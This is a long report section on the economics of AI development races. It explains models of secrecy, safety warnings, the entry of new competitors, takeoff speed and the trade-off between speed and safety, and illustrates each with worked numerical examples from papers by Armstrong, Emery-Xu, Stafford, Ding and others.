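Valuable prizes can increase secrecy. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or hide it. Firms hide it when the prize is large and the law is likely to let a rival that discovers it independently keep using it. When the prize is moderate, they patent and license it, so both firms can use it.

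The same model shows that visibility can change which technology a laggard pursues, as well as how hard it works. Suppose the old technology takes three years on average, while the new one takes 15 months to discover and another year to use. Both firms start by looking for the new technology. If one firm sees the other find it, it goes back to the old one, although that is slower on average. The leader then needs only about another year, and the old technology could succeed at any moment without needing a discovery first. By Kim and Poggi's formulas, the laggard wins 25 per cent of the time if it switches and 22 per cent if it keeps looking. If discoveries are secret, the laggard does not know when to switch.

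### Seeing a rival's setbacks

Firms may also decide sooner if they can see each other's bad news. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that test the same risky project while competing to be the first to invest. In the model, only a flawed project can fail a test, and it eventually does.

Suppose two firms are considering a project that has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Investing costs 0.7, and returns 1 to the first investor if the project is sound. If the project is flawed, each firm's tests fail at a hazard rate of 0.8 a year. By the paper's formulas, firms that see each other's failures invest after about six months without a failure. If failures are private, neither firm invests before about a year, and they may wait longer.

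Keeping test results private delays investment because each firm can rely only on its own tests. Each firm also has to worry that its rival has not invested because it found a flaw and quietly left. Winning the race is then a bad sign, which economists call the winner's curse.

When firms can see each other's failures, they invest sooner but are no less well informed, because two firms' tests provide as much evidence as one firm's tests do in twice the time. The chance that somebody eventually invests in a flawed project is about 43 per cent whether or not failures are public. This result depends on both firms testing the same thing. If two AI systems had different flaws, a developer that shortened its own tests because a rival's had gone well would know less about its own system.

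### Safety warnings as milestones

An AI laboratory may also reveal its progress by warning of a danger, as in Ding's model. In that model, a warning proves that a hazard exists but gives no direct evidence of how advanced the laboratory is.

The laboratory knows privately whether it has reached an important technical milestone. It also runs a safety evaluation, which may find proof of a dangerous capability. If it does, the laboratory can publish a warning or stay silent. Checking the finding and removing sensitive details before publication costs a varying amount of money. Defenders respond to a warning by, for instance, repairing vulnerable software. A warning is also a sign of progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced laboratories. A rival then decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up.

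The rival has more to gain from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced. But the hazard is real, and speeding up could contribute to an accident that would hurt the rival too. In Ding's example, the rival gains 10 by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way, it loses 3 by speeding up, plus another 3 if the hazard is real. After a warning, the rival is therefore willing to speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced.

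In the illustration, 70 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories. If laboratories had to publish every such finding, the rival would always speed up, for an average gain of 1. Ding's general condition for pursuit is similar, in that voluntary warnings provoke some acceleration only if the share of dangerous findings from advanced laboratories exceeds the rival's threshold.

But laboratories can stay silent, and advanced ones do so more often because they have more to lose. Suppose that issuing a warning benefits a laboratory by 4, and that a rival speeding up in response reduces that benefit by 3 for an advanced laboratory and by 1 for a less advanced one. If the rival never sped up, both types would warn equally often and 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, which would make speeding up worthwhile. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced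 laboratories would stay silent that only 44 per cent of warnings would come from them, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

In equilibrium, advanced laboratories publish 18 per cent of their dangerous findings and other laboratories publish 28 per cent. Exactly 60 per cent of these warnings come from advanced laboratories, and at that share the rival does equally well by speeding up or waiting. It speeds up after 60.6 per cent of warnings.

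### Do warnings make accidents less likely?

Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the probability of an accident on average if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it. Publishing a warning takes resources and may shrink the laboratory's lead, so it warns only if it expects the defenders' response to reduce the danger by more than the rival's response increases it.

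The guarantee fails if outsiders reward warnings. In the illustration, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defences, while pursuit raises it by 4. With no warnings, the average probability is 3.6 per cent. The table shows what happens as the outside reward rises. The reward is measured in the same units as the cost of publishing, which ranges from 0 to 12.

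| Outside reward for a warning | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward helps because it leads laboratories to publish warnings they would otherwise withhold. Larger rewards also make pursuit more common, and eventually the harm outweighs the benefit. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60 per cent until pursuit becomes certain. Someone who studied only the published warnings would therefore see no change in who was issuing them, even as rivals responded more aggressively.

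A confidential channel helps considerably. Ding adds the option of telling defenders without the rival finding out, for a reward of 3.25. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders, so they lower the probability of an accident by 2 points, compared with 3 for public warnings. A public warning is worth only 0.25 more to the laboratory than a confidential one. To gain that 0.25, an advanced laboratory that loses 3 if the rival pursues it will accept at most an 8.3 per cent chance of pursuit. If pursuit were any more likely, all advanced laboratories would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to pursue laboratories that still issued public warnings.

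The rate of pursuit per public warning therefore falls from 60.6 to 8.3 per cent. Advanced laboratories now report 31 per cent of their dangerous findings, making about a third of these reports confidentially, and accident probability falls by 0.159 percentage points instead of 0.024. By Ding's formulas, a confidential channel alone would reduce it by 0.125 points, also much more than public warnings alone.

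### How much depends on Ding's assumptions

Ding shows that larger rewards still increase both warnings and pursuit under a wide range of assumptions about publishing costs, and when rivals differ in how costly it is for them to speed up. When rivals differ in this way, though, the share of warnings from advanced laboratories rises slightly with the reward instead of staying fixed.

The safety guarantee is more fragile because it requires the laboratory to give the harm from pursuit as much weight as the benefit of better defences. If pursuit follows 80 per cent of warnings, each warning removes 3 points of risk and adds 3.2. A laboratory that counted only half the added risk, because the rest fell on strangers, would see a net benefit of 1.4 points and might publish. One that underestimated its rival's response could make the same mistake.

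Warnings that bring no outside reward may also be rare. A warning can bring publicity, customers or political influence, and OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, a laboratory that expects such benefits may warn even when the warning increases the danger. When the reward is small or absent, Ding's model also has an equilibrium in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of progress. Ding rules this out only by adding an assumption about how the rival interprets an unexpected warning.

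Real warnings often come with test scores that show directly how capable a system is. The rival then has less to infer, so silence by other advanced laboratories weakens the signal less. If the rival could not catch up, advanced laboratories would have a reason to warn more often instead of less.

A confidential channel works only if the rival learns nothing from it. Ding assumes this, but many companies may have to repair their software after a report, and any of them could leak the news. Public repairs might also reveal that somebody had found a flaw.

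Ding's model has a single rival, which is already in the race, so it leaves out the effect of new entrants on risk. A public warning about a dangerous capability could attract such entrants, because it also shows outsiders that someone has built a system with that capability.

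## Gradual gains compared with a sudden jump

Small steps and a single jump can lead to the same technology, but they leave potential entrants with different choices. After a few small steps, an organisation outside the race has some evidence that the goal is within reach, and nobody has won yet. After a jump, it has much stronger evidence but may have little to gain by joining.

### An example of entry

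In this report's own example of that difference, one winner gets a prize of 100, entry costs 5, all entrants are equally likely to win, and the goal is feasible with probability p. If n firms enter, each expects to win 100p/n, so entry is worthwhile as long as n is at most 20p. Two firms enter when p is 0.1, and twelve enter if visible good news raises p to 0.6.

That sixfold increase happens only if the news is good. Firms with sensible beliefs cannot expect news to raise p on average, because if they did, they would raise it now. Suppose an early result has a 1-in-6 chance of raising p to 0.6 and otherwise shows that the goal is out of reach. Twelve firms then enter one time in six and none enter the rest of the time, so average entry is still two.

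However, visible progress leads more firms to enter when the technology works and fewer when it doesn't. The technology works one time in ten, and in those cases good news always comes first. Twelve firms therefore pursue it whenever it works, instead of two. When it doesn't work, the average number falls from two to about 0.9. The technology can do harm only if someone can build it, so the twelve matters more than the overall average to anyone worried about its dangers.

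Average entry can also change under other assumptions. If only eight organisations could raise the money, good news would bring in eight and the average would fall to 1.3. If p began at 0.04, nobody would enter without news, because even a lone firm would pay 5 to win 4 on average. A 1-in-15 chance of news that raises p to 0.6 would then increase average entry from zero to 0.8.

Mistaken beliefs could matter more. If outsiders put p at 0.1 when it is really 0.3, good news comes half the time and average entry is six. There are signs of such pessimism about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform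 people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. If forecasts keep moving in the same direction, forecasters have probably been underestimating progress, and visible gains will have encouraged more entry than they discouraged.

### What a leader leaves for others

Twelve firms enter at p = 0.6 only if they all start level. If one of them is visibly ahead and has half the total chance of winning, the others share the remaining half, so six of them enter instead of eleven. A sudden jump raises p to 1, because reaching the goal shows that it is feasible, but the winner may already have taken some or all of the prize.

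| What outsiders see | Probability that the goal is feasible | Prize open to outsiders | Outsiders who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 0.1 | 100 | 2 |
| Good news, nobody ahead | 0.6 | 100 | 12 |
| Good news, and a leader with half the chance of winning | 0.6 | 50 | 6 |
| A jump that leaves 30 to win | 1 | 30 | 6 |
| A jump that takes the whole prize | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A jump would have to leave rivals 60 to attract as many firms as good news does when nobody is ahead. How much a jump in AI would leave them depends on how general it was. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which considers AI systems that speed up the development of their successors, expects self-sustaining acceleration to come sooner in narrow fields than across all fields. Breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry might come while progress in messier work stays slow. A narrow jump like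 this would show that the method works while leaving most markets open, so it could attract many firms. A jump in general ability would leave rivals less, especially if its owner could use it to hold them back.

Firms may also foresee that good news will attract many entrants. In the example, a firm that enters before the news will compete with eleven others if the news is good. It would do better to wait, because it would spend 5 and expect to win only about 0.8. The exception is a firm whose early start would make it as likely to win as all its rivals combined. That firm would expect to win exactly 5 and so break even. One firm will therefore probably enter early, and six more will enter together if the news is good.

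### Why entrants arrive in a rush

The followers in that example arrive together because they all hear the same news. Anderson, Smith and Park (2017) showed in *Rushes in Large Timing Games* that rushes can also happen without news. In their model, a very large number of identical players each choose one moment to act. The value of acting grows until a "harvest time" and then declines. It also depends on how many others have already acted. Players rush if the best place in the order is between first and last.

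Entering AI may well be harder for the first and last companies than for those in between. The first has to convince sceptical investors and train its own specialists. By the time the last enters, others have taken the customers and the best researchers.

Players will spread their entry over time only if every moment is equally attractive. Before the harvest time, entry becomes more valuable over time, so a later place in the order has to be worth less, or everybody would wait. But near the front of the order, a later place is worth more, so a player there would gain from both the delay and the later place. These players therefore enter all at once, and each can expect the average value of the places they fill.

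*Greed, Fear, and Rushes* (Park and Smith, 2009), an earlier version of the theory, explains when the rush comes. If first place is worth more than the average place, players are fearful and rush before the harvest time. If last place is worth more than average, they are greedy and rush after it. Law firms rush early when they recruit interns before the students have started their degrees. Investors rushed late when they sold their internet shares in March 2000, after the companies' profits had peaked.

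Park and Smith's formula estimates the size of a rush. In one example, the average place is worth 1, the first 1.08 and the last 0.58, and the best place is a quarter of the way through the order. The rush includes 37.5 per cent of the players and happens when the value of entering reaches 52 per cent of its peak. If that value grows steadily from zero over 24 months, the rush comes after about a year and the other players enter gradually during the second year. Each player ends up with 58 per cent of what they would have averaged if they had all waited until month 24. If fear is stronger and the best place is a tenth of the way through, the rush shrinks to 15 per cent of the players and comes after about eight months.

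A jump has a different effect in this example. Suppose news raises the value of entering from almost nothing to 60 per cent of its peak. Even a player who waited until the harvest time and entered last would get only 58 per cent, so everybody enters immediately, which Anderson and colleagues call panic. If the news raises the value to between 52 and 58 per cent, some players enter at once, nobody enters for a while, and then the rest enter gradually. The model fixes the number of players, and all of them eventually enter, so it can explain when players enter but not how many do. It suggests that a jump that leaves enough to win would compress entry into a much shorter period than gradual growth would.

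### How gradual progress is likely to be

Forecasters call the rapid growth in AI's abilities or effects around the arrival of AGI the *takeoff*, and they measure its speed in different ways. As Sarma and colleagues explain, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) instead defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A laboratory that made rapid gains in private could have a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition well before its gains affected world output.

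Takeoff speed affects competition because a fast takeoff might leave rivals no time to react. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, writes that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky originally imagined a single project whose AI improves itself until the project has a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thought a gradual takeoff more likely, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. Somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would have transformed the world before AGI arrived. Rivals and investors would then see AGI coming and have time to compete for it.

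Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated this argument in detail. Yudkowsky objected that a system with nearly all the technology of a later one may have very little of its effect. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other methods, but AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start doing so. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay, arguing that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make useful AI and will probably find that usefulness grows more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce much wider abilities.

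Yudkowsky also objects that a slightly worse system may exist without producing "the exciting result which led to a boardroom decision" to invest $100 million. Competitors can therefore react suddenly to technically gradual progress, as investors did after DeepSeek's release.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that large jumps in progress relative to inputs, such as research effort and computing power, are rare in fields that people have worked hard to improve. Progress in these fields comes from solving many subproblems, so a breakthrough on one often makes little difference to the total. But if AI speeds up AI research, the inputs could grow so quickly that progress accelerates drastically in calendar time.

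A scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how abrupt a smooth takeoff could be. Based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Research becomes 28 times as fast during that period, and the leading system covers the upper half of the range between those two levels in the last three months. A newcomer that needs a year to raise money, hire staff and obtain chips would have to commit in the first six months, before most of the gains were visible. Gradual progress before the takeoff would therefore attract many more entrants than gradual progress during it.

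A gradual takeoff doesn't necessarily come later than a sudden one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a forum post, points out that "slow" in this debate usually means smooth, and tentatively suggests that smooth progress would take less calendar time on average. Useful early systems give people warning, but they also bring in money and help with research, which may make the danger arrive sooner.

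### Whether gradual progress keeps rivals close

Many competitors may see gradual progress and still be unable to keep up. Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project decisively ahead. If AI produced changes like those of the Industrial Revolution, but 30 times as fast, a one-year lead would equal 30 years of industrial progress. A nineteenth-century country 30 years ahead of its neighbours would have had a large military advantage.

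Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later called a key part of the original argument flawed and offered an improved version. The comparison depends on how quickly rivals can copy. If AI also made copying 30 times as fast, a lead that once lasted a year would last 12 days, and the leader would be no further ahead than before.

Whether small organisations can join depends on how much of the earlier work is public. Bostrom illustrated this with a model in which building an AI requires several key ideas and each researcher finds each idea at random at a constant rate. Suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding a particular idea in a certain time. A group of ten then has a 63 per cent chance, 6.6 times as high. If each has to find three ideas, the group is about 290 times as likely to find them all in that time. If two of the ideas are already public,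 the group is only 6.6 times as likely to find the third.

Bostrom considered this model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why a long series of published advances could bring in small teams that a secret jump would shut out. This effect depends on developers publishing their methods, because test scores alone would not give a small team any of the missing ideas. The model also leaves out the advantage in computing power that large developers now have.

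### Whether holding back stores up a jump

One argument for building AI quickly is that delay would make later progress more sudden. While developers wait, computers get cheaper and algorithms improve, and whoever resumes can use all the gains at once. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after a four-year pause the next system could use four times as much computing power for the same money, and nobody would have seen the systems in between. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that it may be safest to develop AGI soon as well as gradually.

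If AI chips accumulate during a pause in development, the pause could replace a series of visible steps with a sudden jump, which might mean fewer competitors but also less warning. But companies build many AI chips because they expect to train larger models, so a pause that reduced investment would also reduce the stockpile. Developers could also resume in small steps if no rival forced them to hurry.

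*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that the largest stored gain is in software efficiency, and that developers use it up fastest once takeoff begins. But its results don't generally favour spending more now. Investing earlier doesn't change the top speed of takeoff if investment would reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, and investing more makes takeoff considerably faster if it would begin before investment reached that maximum. The strongest reason for moving early therefore depends on gains that would accumulate regardless of what AI companies did.

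A pause in releases differs from a pause in research because the company keeps improving its models out of sight. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to race ahead in secret. Pausing research while keeping existing models in use avoids this problem and can still allow learning. In its scenario, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that learning continues at half its usual speed if a developer stops research and gives all its computing power to customers.

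### Crowding and the time to prepare

The case for gradual progress is strongest where people need experience of a technology to deal with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that faster change probably costs more to adjust to, for example because workers have less time to find new jobs. OpenAI supported gradual release in its 2023 plan, but listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead it to change its policy of continuous deployment. The company also expected the final stages of the transition to be quick, even if the transition started slowly.

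A developer can release its advances gradually without rushing, taking months over safety if its competitors leave it the time. In 2025, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a belief in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that releasing GPT-2 in stages had already been a form of gradual deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

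Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence to work without that pressure. The company initially planned to build superintelligence without releasing weaker products first. In November 2025 Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this would insulate the company from the "rat race" of the market and the difficult trade-offs that come with it. But he now put more weight on deploying AI incrementally, because even most people who work on AI cannot imagine much more powerful systems until they see them. He predicted that as AI comes to feel more powerful, companies will become "much more paranoid" and fierce competitors will work together on safety.

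If Sutskever is right, visible progress could attract more competitors but also make them more careful. Yudkowsky doubted that warnings would have so much effect. He observed that during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. His example suggests that gradual progress attracts competitors more easily than it prompts preparation, because entry requires only that some investors see a chance of profit, while preparation requires governments and companies to agree on what the danger is and act on it. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* weighs several such considerations and still concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall, though it isn't clearly safer in every respect.

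Years of gradual progress help with safety work that people can do early, but not with controls that have to wait until the rest of the system works, as in Bostrom's six-month example. Bostrom added that safety measures may also make a system perform worse. If a safe version ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer far ahead could use the safe version for a while, but one with close rivals might lose its lead. Having more teams could also leave fewer resources for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, in some models, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

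Gradual progress thus tends to give more time for early preparation but less for the last stage, because of the crowding that comes with it. The AI Futures Project's judgements suggest that the last stage could matter a great deal. In the scenario based on them, going through the takeoff at full speed carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, which falls to about 40 per cent if the government limits the risk each company may take. Such limits would restrain all three leading companies, so competition between them would matter less. But the government can impose them only because the lead over an outside rival allows about a year of delay. If visible progress had helped that rival catch up, there would be much less time for delay.

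These numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and a long period of gradual progress might also make the limits easier to pass into law. Gradual and visible progress seems safer if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, because early preparation can then solve most of the problems. If the worst problems appear only near the end, a leader with few close rivals would be better placed to solve them, provided it used its lead for safety work. An agreement could provide time at the end without such a lead. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would let the world act together, including by slowing frontier development when safety work needs to catch up.

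## Models in which going faster means taking less care

Close rivals endanger safety only if developers respond by taking less care. Firms in patent-race models cannot do this. In models of dangerous technologies, competitors choose how careful to be, and taking more care slows them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one such model, which several later authors use as a starting point.

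### Capability minus safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. The number μ determines how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 10, teams usually differ so much in ability that giving up safety would seldom change which team wins, whereas it often would if μ is 0.5.

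Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the extra chance is worth εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(ne). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

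If each team knows only its own capability, x, the same reasoning gives s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks. They rarely win, so carelessness does them little harm on average.

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

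Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Probability of disaster when μ is low | Probability of disaster when μ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(ne), if μ < ne | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)), if μ < ne − e + 1 | (ne − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

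The last row shows that when all teams can see one another, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the leader's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. With n teams, that gap averages μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five.

### How much danger comes from entry and how much from information

The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

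| Enmity | μ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. But in the first row, nearly all of the increase comes from each team learning its own capability, which doubles the risk. Making capabilities visible to other teams adds only 2 points. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 had close to no information, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that now test their models constantly are probably closer to the private case, in which each team knows only its own capability.

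In the first two rows, entry affects risk far more than visibility does. Going from two teams to five adds 25 points of risk if capabilities are private and 23 if they are public.

When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the race is safer if teams can see each other's capabilities. A leader that can see it is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution. If it couldn't see its rival, it would need a capability of 1.5 to do the same, and no team has that much. But this benefit could disappear if two more teams join. Two teams that hide their capabilities have a 56 per cent risk of disaster. If they reveal them, the risk is 42 per cent, but it rises to 53 per cent if one more team enters and 61 per cent if two do.

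The last two rows show the opposite pattern. When ability matters a great deal, private information is dangerous only if every team is weak. This is rare and becomes rarer as teams join, so entry slightly reduces the risk. With public information, the danger comes from a team close behind the leader, which is more likely when there are more teams, so visibility and entry are most harmful together.

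### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. A lead of one-thousandth is enough to win, so two equally capable teams that can see each other keep cutting safety until they have none left. Real developers can't be sure that skipping a month of tests will put them first, and the runner-up may still do well. In a forum summary of their research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager called the assumption unrealistic and observed that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results while still investing significantly in safety. This investment is evidence against a complete collapse of safety, but it doesn't show how much the laboratories would have invested without rivals.

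In their formal model of two states, Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced the sharp cutoff with a probability. If a state's capability minus its safety is higher than its rival's by k, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how surely a small advantage in performance wins it. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

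When equally capable rivals are level, a state that lowers its safety s by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4. At enmity e, that gain is worth mεse/4, while the extra danger reduces the state's expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance at s = 2/(me), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is zero if m is 2, 44 per cent if m is 4 and 63 per cent if m is 6.

Solving the same equations for unequal states shows that uncertainty about who will win is also harmful. The table again uses an enmity of 0.9 and assumes that each state can see the other's capability.

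| Leader's advantage in capability | Disaster risk if the higher score always wins | Disaster risk if m is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 13% |

Close races become much safer because cutting corners gains less. Lopsided races become more dangerous because the laggard, which takes less care, sometimes wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the risk under public and private information for a range of values of m. In the case they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private information is riskier until m reaches about 6, and public information is riskier above that. At an m of 6, a state that dropped all its precautions would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival more than 99 per cent of the time, so public information is riskier only when cutting corners is a very reliable way to win.

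The crossover occurs because the danger comes from different states in the two cases. With public information, it comes mostly from near-equals, whose chances are close to even, which is when a small change in safety affects the result most. The size of that effect depends on m, so these states quickly become careful again as m falls. With private information, the danger comes mostly from weak states that fear they are behind, and they respond more slowly to a fall in m. The difference in risk can be small even at very high decisiveness. If the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent for both kinds of information in the plotted case.

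Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in novel fields, where luck and new ideas matter, and high when a technology is an improved version of an existing one. They conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. But outsiders also have the most to learn early on about whether the goal is feasible, so early openness could attract new competitors while making existing ones more careful.

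They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers run dangerous tests too, each competitor bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but provides only part of everyone's protection. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the danger, each chooses 55 per cent as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This figure does not hold if the state would otherwise have chosen close to the maximum. If every serious developer runs dangerous experiments, the 2013 model probably understates the harm from new developers joining the race.

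### A laggard that could wait

Competitors in these models don't have the option to wait until they know how to build the technology safely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) adds that option and finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

In one model, two states climb through three levels of knowledge, and each can see the other's level. In each period, both have the same fixed chance of moving up. A state can wait or deploy the technology. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build gives it the best chance of winning but may cause a disaster. A weaker version carries less risk, and at the third level the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

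A laggard may gamble when enmity is high. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 29 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and deploying is worth −0.47, so it deploys. At an enmity of 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and deploying is worth −0.23, so it waits.

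If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, perhaps with a 1 per cent chance of disaster instead of 11 per cent. It no longer has to be reckless to avoid defeat. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology gives it a real chance of winning. The leader may also take more risk to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

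This seems to contradict the models in which near-equals are the most dangerous. But in those models near-equals can't improve their safety by waiting, while here each has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version. Which description fits AI better depends on whether a developer that waits learns how to make its system safe before a rival deploys.

Stafford and colleagues assume that competitors always see each other's knowledge, so they do not compare visibility with secrecy. They do consider a world in which cyber-espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. Two hostile states with equal knowledge might take fewer risks than a leader and a desperate state far behind it. But openness could also give a state with no hope of winning just enough knowledge to make a gamble worthwhile, and a state with a temporary lead would have a reason to use it before others caught up. They suspect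 that more competitors would make such a world more dangerous, because each would have less chance of winning by waiting.

Visible safety research can backfire in a similar way. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version while one is ahead if deployment carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If research reduces that risk to below 17 per cent, both deploy it throughout the race, and the total risk can rise. Further improvements then reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying that version throughout the race and can't become any less cautious.

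### More firms in the race

Adding firms can reduce safety even if no two firms are close in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) explained the mechanism in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*. The chance of catastrophe depends on how much the winning firm has favoured speed over safety. Each additional rival makes a firm's speed less likely to decide the race, which weakens its reason to hurry. But each rival also makes the firm less likely to win, and a firm suffers from its own haste only if it wins, so its reason to be careful weakens too. The second effect is stronger, so the industry moves faster and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

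If there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose ten equally matched firms compete for a prize of 90, with a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. On average, a firm in the race gains 5.4 from the prize and loses 40 from the catastrophe. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if it withdrew, it would give up its chance at the prize and still face nearly all of the danger. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

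In the model, extra resources can make AGI safer when few firms are competing, so policies that limit every firm's computing power could do harm in a concentrated industry.

However, the result about the number of firms assumes the firms share a fixed pool of resources. New AI companies often bring in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. This could let established firms keep their safety budgets, but it would also add to the total spent on speed.

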